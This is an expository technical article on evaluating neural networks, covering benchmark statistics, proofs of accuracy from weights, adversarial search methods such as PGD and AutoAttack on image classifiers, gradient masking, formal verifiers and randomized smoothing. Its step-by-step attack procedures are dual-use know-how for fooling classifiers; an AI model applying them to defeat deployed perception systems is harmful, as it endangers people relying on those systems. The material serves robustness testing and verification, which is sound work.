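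The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the probability that a model gives 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of the four questions in a family. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%.

The stricter measure penalises occasional mistakes heavily. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers avoid the wrong one, so the score for four right answers is 33%. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. Small differences between models therefore grow. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on families.

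If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

The traffic-sign classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so testing it on an image twice would add nothing. Testing it on variants of the image would be useful, however. Among the twelve best language models, most of the question families with any failure had only one question that caused failures, so a tester who tried only one of the other three would have seen no problem.

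Because questions in a family are related, Kelly and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random. This gives GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% a margin of 1.5 points. Treating its 3,264 answers as independent would have given a margin of 0.5 points.

While writing the test, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so the scores don't estimate accuracy on easy questions in general. This selection also favors faulty questions, and a final audit removed 115 of 251 question families for problems such as ambiguity or a wrong reference answer. People who tried the original questions in the final set got 90.8% of them right.

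### Proving a lower bound from the weights

All these estimates depend on samples, which can be misleading by chance. The only certain alternative used to be running the network on every possible input, which is infeasible for images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs without trying each one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to infer a network's method from its weights and activations.

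Their task was to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and each is equally likely. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer has an attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the result. The researchers found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that receives the most attention. They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs:

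| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simplified versions of an input, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original. The shortest proof saves more work by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for that group.

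Such assumptions weaken the guarantees of shorter proofs. Wherever the explanation of the network is incomplete, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which every error pushes the answer in the wrong direction, even though the actual errors may be tiny and partly cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these worst cases as a key obstacle. Some of their short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003% for networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time.

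For this task, testing on 10,000 random inputs would estimate the accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. This is much more precise than the shorter proofs, but only the proofs give certainty.

Finding a short proof of a network's accuracy requires understanding its internals, but the proof remains valid even if that understanding is wrong. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) required their verification program to return a true lower bound on accuracy whatever explanation of the network it received, so a bad explanation leads to a useless bound, such as 0%, but not a false one.

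The proof therefore also tests the explanation. The networks in that study learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on the study's explanation ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee.

Progress towards larger networks has been limited. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a kind of layer that earlier work on small arithmetic networks had left unexplained. Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks down the activations of several layers into a shared set of features. In tests on small language models, the method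 gave meaningful bounds within a single layer but not for a whole model.

The problem is easier if an estimate is enough. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this outperformed sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew for rarer events, where sampling needs millions of images. But these networks had random weights rather than trained ones, and the estimates come without a guarantee.

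Both approaches also need a mathematical description of the inputs. This is easy to give for four equally likely numbers, but nobody has one for street scenes, so we still have to estimate the pedestrian detector's accuracy from samples. Certified accuracy combines testing with proof by counting the test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that small alterations cannot change the answer.

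## Choosing the small changes to test and searching for failures

Certified accuracy depends on what counts as a small change. For the traffic-sign classifier, someone first has to decide which pictures are so close to a given photograph of a stop sign that the answer must stay "stop". A program can then search those pictures for a failure or try to prove that there is none.

### Local robustness and the perturbation radius

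Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. An image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the perturbation radius ε is the largest change that the check allows. The images within this radius form the ε-ball around x:

B(x) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i}

A network is locally robust at x if it assigns every image in B(x) to the same class as x. That class can be wrong, so a network that labels every image "stop" is locally robust everywhere. Testers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images x that the network classifies correctly and for which a search finds no counterexample in B(x).

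This ball limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single value. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists three other common measures. L0 counts the values that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance. If one value changes by 3, another by 4 and the rest stay the same, the L0 distance is 2, L1 is 7, L2 is 5 and L∞ is 4. A small L0 ball allows a few pixels to change completely, as they might if there were a speck of dirt on the lens, while a small L∞ ball allows every pixel to change slightly.

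The most common radius for small colour photographs is an L∞ distance of 8/255. Software divides each stored red, green or blue value by 255 before passing it to the network, so this radius lets a stored value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. Few people would notice the difference. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", has images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel and 3,072 in total. With up to 17 choices per value, one ball still contains up to 17³⁰⁷² different image files, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

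### Searching with the gradient

Adding random noise is a poor way to search such a ball for failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's score for the correct class is 2 higher than its next-best score, and that changing any one of the 3,072 values by one unit raises or lowers this lead by 0.05. Moving every value by 8/255 in a random direction typically changes the lead by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. Moving each value by the same amount in whichever direction reduces the lead lowers it by 4.8, so the classifier's answer changes.

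The gradient, a list of slopes with one for each input value, supplies these directions. Software computes it from the weights with about as much computation as running the network. The search tries to increase a single number, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. The loss is 0.17 at a confidence of 0.84 and 2.2 at 0.11.

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full radius in the direction that increases the loss L:

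x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

This works well if the slopes stay roughly the same across the ball. In a ReLU network they change whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, so one long step can miss a counterexample. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step, such as 2/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
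4. Put any value that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. A stored value that started at 100 and has just moved from 107 to 109 goes back to 108. This is the projection.
5. Run the network on the result. If the class has changed, the image is a counterexample. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

PGD can miss a counterexample because its step size is badly chosen or because the cross-entropy loss gives it no useful direction. To reduce both risks, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four searches into a suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other a loss based on the gaps between scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest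 change that alters the class. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that bring the scores closer to a mistake. An image counts as a failure if any of the four finds a counterexample.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks that other researchers had presented as robust. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

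Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. For one of these networks, the cross-entropy version of PGD gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%, but the other version found a counterexample for every image, so the true robust accuracy was 0%. For a network without randomness, a robust accuracy obtained by searching is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search could lower it. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

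### Current scores

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the leaderboard's results for 98 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The best network classifies 93.6% of the test images correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so these small changes turn its correct answer into a wrong one for roughly 18% of the images. Across all 98 networks, the average accuracy is 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack.

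These networks were built to resist such changes, mostly by training on altered images. They are less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5%, partly because they often use older designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, their accuracy is 7.6 points lower on average. On ImageNet, the average robust accuracy of 30 networks is 46.69%, even though the radius is only 4/255.

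### When the ball is too small

The radius matters more than the choice of search, because it determines which changes a pass covers. The competition's questions about the traffic-sign classifiers use radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, around three test images per network. If the camera moves and the sign shifts sideways by one pixel, some values along the edge between the red field and the white border can change by 200. That is far more than the largest radius, so a pass at every radius does not show how the network would classify the shifted image.

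Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distances between images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The two closest test images are 0.33 apart in L∞ distance, and most images are much further from their nearest neighbour. A ball of radius 0.1 around a test image of a 3 therefore contains no other test image. Robustness within that ball matters if someone may tamper with the pixels or if the camera adds slight noise, but it does not show that the network can correctly classify a 3 written by someone else.

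### When the true class changes inside the ball

A larger ball covers more of the changes that matter, but it may also contain images of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images around MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found an image of a different digit that lay close to it after a slight rotation or shift, then used that image to alter the original within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

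At a radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images, and the handmade alterations succeeded 88% of the time. The researchers then tested the altered images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. Its answer matched people's on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The network kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, but for many of these images that answer had become wrong.

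Making a network more robust made this error more common. On the program's successful alterations at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 never agreed with them.

Choosing a radius smaller than 0.4 may not solve the problem, because there may be no single right radius, even for one image. Suppose the nearest picture of a different class lies at distance 0.35 from a handwritten 3, while another picture, at distance 0.38, still shows a 3 with some grey smudges. A radius of 0.3 is too small to include the smudged 3, but a radius of 0.4 also requires the network to label the nearer picture a 3, which is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same L2 distance as noise that people can't see.

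A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every picture of a 3 closer to a given 3 than any picture of another digit. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because no network was yet strongly robust on harder images. Four years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify these altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four named the original class, or if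 one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the alterations had produced a recognisable object of that class.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full altered test set would be about 90%, so 100% is not a sensible target. The estimate is rough because three researchers are a small and unusual sample. Tiny photographs are also hard to recognise, and the same people were only about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images.

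*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection to the standard radius, arguing that changes of this size are unrealistic because even a simple detector recognises almost all the altered images. This objection matters more if the concern is a deliberate attacker who has to get past such a detector than if the tester wants to know how the network reacts to harmless changes.

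### Neighbourhoods defined by meaning

A tester can describe a change in the world and ask which inputs it would produce, instead of limiting the change in each pixel. Three of the benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues do this, each using a different component to translate the change into numbers.

In the MetaRoom benchmark, a classifier has to recognise 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The benchmark's designers use a dense cloud of measured 3D points to calculate the picture the camera would take from each position. They record the lowest and highest value of every pixel over the whole movement, and the verifier has to consider every combination of values within these limits.

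How well a proof applies to the real camera depends on the accuracy of the point cloud and the projection. If the scan puts a shiny surface in the wrong place, the proof covers pictures that the camera would never take and may leave out ones that it would. The pixel limits introduce a milder error by also allowing combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. A proof is still valid for the calculated pictures, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice. The movements are also tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres in either direction. A tester would need about 1,000 such intervals to cover one centimetre in either direction.

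The benchmark dist_shift tests a digit classifier on slanted handwriting. A generative network takes a digit and a point in its latent space and produces an image of the digit with a slant. The designers connect this network to the classifier and treat the two as one network. They fix the digit and let the latent point vary within a ball around a typical slant, and the classifier must classify every resulting image correctly. A slant can change many pixels from black to white, so an L∞ ball around the original image large enough to include the slanted version would also include a uniform grey square.

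The relevance of this proof depends on how well the generative model captures real variation. If the model never produces the steep slant of some people's handwriting, the classifier can pass and still misread their writing. If the model turns a 7 into an illegible scribble, the verifier may report a counterexample that doesn't show a real fault in the classifier.

For text, the safeNLP benchmark uses sentences that mean the same thing. One of its two tasks is to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The designers create versions of a sentence by changing characters and words and by using a language model, Vicuna. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turns each version into a vector, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The neighbourhood is the smallest box that contains all the versions, and a small classifier must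 give the correct answer for every point in it.

The proof's meaning therefore depends on both the rewriting and the vectors. If a rewrite changes the question, the proof succeeds only if the network answers it wrongly. If Sentence-BERT places a genuine paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't cover it. The box also contains points far from the sentences that define it. If each sentence were represented by two numbers, versions at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1) would produce a box that includes (0.5, 0.7). That point may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning.

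None of these checks requires interpreting the hidden units of the classifier under test. But dist_shift and safeNLP depend on the assumption that positions in another network's latent space have particular meanings, and the proof does not establish that they do.

### Signs of a misleading result

The search method is the first thing to check in a reported robust accuracy. A result from the one-step method alone is weak evidence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests repeating the test with a stronger attack, since the accuracy of a truly robust network should not drop much. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a fuller test, with results for the one-step method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, another gradient attack and AutoAttack. It also reports a combined result that counts an image as a failure if any of the individual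 attacks succeeds.

A network's gradients can also be useless to the search without the network being any more robust. Suppose someone multiplies all the scores of the traffic-sign classifier by 100, so that 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100. The order of the scores stays the same for every image, so the answers and counterexamples don't change. But the confidence in "stop" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient then become zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

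AutoAttack's other loss avoids this by dividing the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The result is 2/3 before and after the multiplication. On one published network with vanishing gradients, the cross-entropy version of PGD gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, whereas the full suite gave 40.22%.

Comparing attacks often reveals hidden gradients. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that sees only the scores, so it should find at least as many counterexamples. In the network whose robust accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0%, Square Attack, which sees only the scores, brought the figure down to 35.82% on its own, a clear warning that the first gradient search had failed. Similarly, an attack that takes one step should not find more counterexamples than one that takes many. Another quick check is to raise the radius to 0.5. Every image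 can then be turned the same grey, which the network can give only one answer, so robust accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. If the measured figure is higher, the search has missed counterexamples.

Passing such checks is not enough. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found networks that generally passed the usual tests but still appeared to hide their gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomised combinations of networks with near-record scores under AutoAttack but almost no accuracy under attacks designed specifically for them. RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness when classifying because tailored attacks often break them, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

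A network also looks more robust when the percentage is taken only over the images it classified correctly before the attack. The leaderboard's best network withstands AutoAttack on 75.28% of all test images, but on 80.4% of those it classified correctly. Some researchers attack only the correctly classified images, which makes sense when comparing attacks on the same network. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this for three robust networks, which leaves between 8,174 and 9,006 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each. The resulting percentages are not comparable between networks, because each network is tested on a different set of images. The ranking of two networks can even reverse. If one network is right on 95% of images and withstands attack on 60% of those, and another is right on 80% and withstands attack on 70% of those, the second looks more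 robust, but its robust accuracy over all images is 56%, compared with 57% for the first.

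## Proving that small changes cannot alter the output

A network is locally robust at an image if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the ε-ball around that image. To prove this, a verifier looks for a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, that holds everywhere in the ball. If this bound is positive for every rival, the network is locally robust at that image.

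A network with two inputs, two hidden units and a single rival class is enough to show the main methods. Its margin m is calculated as follows:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 0.37

For the input (1, 0.5), z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 0.5, so the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.63. The verifier must check whether the margin stays positive when each input changes by up to ε.

### Interval bounds

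Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value of each number in the network, one layer at a time. For ε = 0.2, the steps are:

1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. z₁ lies between 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9.
3. z₂ lies between 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.
4. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
5. m is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.37 = −0.17.

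The bound is negative, so it does not prove that the output stays the same. It is also too pessimistic, because it combines z₁ = 1.1, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.8, with z₂ = 0.9, which occurs only when x₁ is 1.2. The method does not account for both units depending on the same x₁. The method is very fast, but in a deep network this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps formulas instead of ranges. Both hidden units are positive throughout the ball, so each ReLU can be replaced by its input:

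m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.37 = 2x₂ − 0.37

Now x₁ cancels out. The smallest allowed x₂ is 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.23, which proves robustness at ε = 0.2.

At ε = 0.3, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. The range of z₁ is 0.9 to 2.1, but z₂ can now be anything from −0.1 to 1.1. A unit like this, which is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, is called unstable. No single linear formula describes it, so the method uses a straight line that is never below the ReLU. The best such line joins its values at the two ends of the range, 0 and 1.1:

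ReLU(z₂) ≤ (11/12)(z₂ + 0.1)

Putting this into the margin gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.37 = (1/12)x₁ + (23/12)x₂ − 0.4617,

with the last number rounded. Both inputs have positive coefficients, so the lowest value is at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where the bound is −0.02. This is much better than the interval bound of −0.57 but still not a proof. At that corner z₂ is 0.5, while the line gives 0.55. This error of 0.05 is the whole difference between the bound and the true margin, 0.03.

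CROWN, a widely used version of this method, starts at the output and substitutes formulas layer by layer until only the inputs remain. When a formula adds an unstable unit instead of subtracting it, CROWN needs a line below the ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The extension α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

### Branch-and-bound

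If the bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called branch-and-bound. The verifier looks for a counterexample and computes a lower bound on the margin. If it finds no counterexample and the bound isn't positive, it splits the case in two and repeats the procedure on each part. It has a proof once every case has a positive bound.

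In the example, the obvious split is on the sign of z₂:

- If z₂ is at least 0, its ReLU equals z₂, so m = 2x₂ − 0.37. With x₂ at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.03.
- If z₂ is at most 0, its ReLU is 0, so m = z₁ − 0.37. With z₁ at least 0.9, the margin is at least 0.53.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input in the ball. This proves that the network is robust at ε = 0.3 without requiring us to know what z₁ or z₂ stands for.

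The second bound can be raised by using the condition that defines its case, z₂ ≤ 0. Adding z₂ to the margin cannot increase it, so m ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 0.37 = 2x₁ − 0.37 ≥ 1.03. β-CROWN uses such conditions in this way, with an adjustable multiplier β for each one. In a large network, these better bounds can make many further splits unnecessary.

Unstable ReLU units matter because the number of cases can double each time a verifier splits on one, so twenty of them allow more than a million combinations of on and off. Verifiers can also split the range of an input, but De Palma and colleagues note that splitting on ReLU units works better when there are many inputs, as in images.

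Splitting cannot prove a false property. Robustness fails at ε = 0.32 because the ball around (1, 0.5) includes (1, 0.18), where the margin is −0.01. The exact robustness radius at (1, 0.5) is 0.315, where the smallest margin is zero.

### Exact solvers and the worst case

Mixed-integer programming hands the case distinction to a general-purpose solver, which finds the smallest value of a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers. For the unstable unit at ε = 0.3, let a stand for ReLU(z₂) and let d be either 0 or 1. Four conditions describe the unit exactly:

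a ≥ 0, a ≥ z₂, a ≤ 1.1d, a ≤ z₂ + 0.1(1 − d)

If d is 1, the constraints force a to equal z₂, and if d is 0, they force a to be 0. If the solver may also use fractions for d, the straight line used above gives the largest possible a. Using linear bounds therefore means solving an easier version of the same problem.

The solver can also find the exact radius directly, as in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026). It looks for the smallest change that reduces the margin over another class to zero, instead of fixing ε and minimising the margin.

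Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy all the linear conditions. It then repairs units whose output does not equal the ReLU of their input. If a unit keeps needing repairs, Reluplex considers the unit's two cases separately.

Its best-known test used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

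Exact checking can still be very slow in the worst case. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a counterexample can be confirmed quickly. It is among the hardest problems in NP because any 3-SAT problem can be translated into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

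A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", the unit ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. An output that subtracts all such units from 1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Further units can exclude input values between 0 and 1, such as ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

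Despite this result, not every network is hard to verify. One benchmark in the competition consists of 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, translated into small networks, and four tools settled all of them. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. But Troxell and colleagues found that, when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs, the share of unstable units had little effect on the timeout rate.

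### Certified accuracy

A network's robust accuracy is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy may underestimate robust accuracy because the verifier can run out of time on images that are robust.

Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN 60,000 times, on 10,000 images for each of six networks, and 2,994 of the runs timed out. These results show how far apart the limits can be.

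| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

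If every image on which the verifier timed out at 2/255 were robust, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wide network's 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

Kaulen trained all six networks to be easier to verify. An ordinary network's interval bounds are usually far too wide to prove anything, but training can adjust the weights to narrow them. He used an existing method, MTL-IBP, which combines the loss on images altered by an attack with a worst-case loss calculated from interval bounds. Networks trained this way are much less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

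At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while the leading network on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under attack. These are different networks, and a large network may be robust at many images where no current verifier can prove it. The gap therefore doesn't mean that about 40% of the leading network's answers have undiscovered counterexamples.

Verifying several images together can save time. BaVerLy, a verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, follows each image's ball separately through the first layers. It then combines balls of the same class that turn on similar sets of units, and tries to prove robustness for the combined set. If the proof fails, BaVerLy removes a ball that may not be robust, checks it on its own and continues with the others. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the images one by one.

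### Differences between training runs

Certified accuracy can vary widely between networks with almost the same test accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST digits with different random seeds, the numbers that control the random choices in training. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove robustness at 100 test images. At a radius of 0.007, it succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

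Part of the reason is that the average falls steeply around this radius, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. Two networks that differ only slightly in robustness can therefore have very different scores. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. This is a good reason to train several networks before claiming that one method beats another. However, Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less.

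For someone approving a single network, a proof about that network remains valid however its sister networks perform, but it doesn't carry over if the maker retrains the network. The best of several seeds also may not remain the best on new images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST, but as low as 0.31 at one radius for the Mars pictures. Scores based on 50 images are uncertain by several points, which would weaken the correlation even if some seeds really were better. As with accuracy, a buyer should therefore measure the chosen network again on new images.

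### Randomized smoothing

For networks that are too large for these methods, randomized smoothing offers a weaker guarantee. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network answers "stop" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier also answers "stop" for every image within the L2 distance

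R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates "stop" from the other answers. A share p of the noisy copies lies on the "stop" side if the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image that distance to the boundary leaves only half the copies on the "stop" side. With a boundary of any other shape, the image has to move at least as far before "stop" loses its majority.

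We can't run the network on every possible noisy copy, so we estimate p from a random sample. Suppose the network answers "stop" for all of 1,000 random copies. If p were below 0.9931, a unanimous result would have less than a 0.1% chance. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62, with 99.9% confidence. If the network answered "stop" for all of 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to about 0.95.

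The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. If a tester certifies 10,000 images this way, about ten of the certificates could be false. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each image, which may be too slow for a car that needs to brake.

An L2 radius also covers less than it may seem to. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74. A radius of 0.62 covers such changes only up to about 2.8/255 per value. Smoothing has the advantage of treating the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or layer types.

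### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition tests what verifiers can do in limited time. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. Some instances concern properties other than robustness, such as limits on a controller's output. The regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. The smallest networks had about 100 constants, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million.

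| Tool | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and solved 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, only runs PGD and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without branch-and-bound. It still solved 46%, which means many of the instances are easy.

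Vibecheck came second, well ahead of tools that specialists had developed for years, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques with a new branch-and-bound solver.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change, but it settled 123 of 200 questions about two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, at a radius of 1/255. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed questions that a basic method could easily answer.

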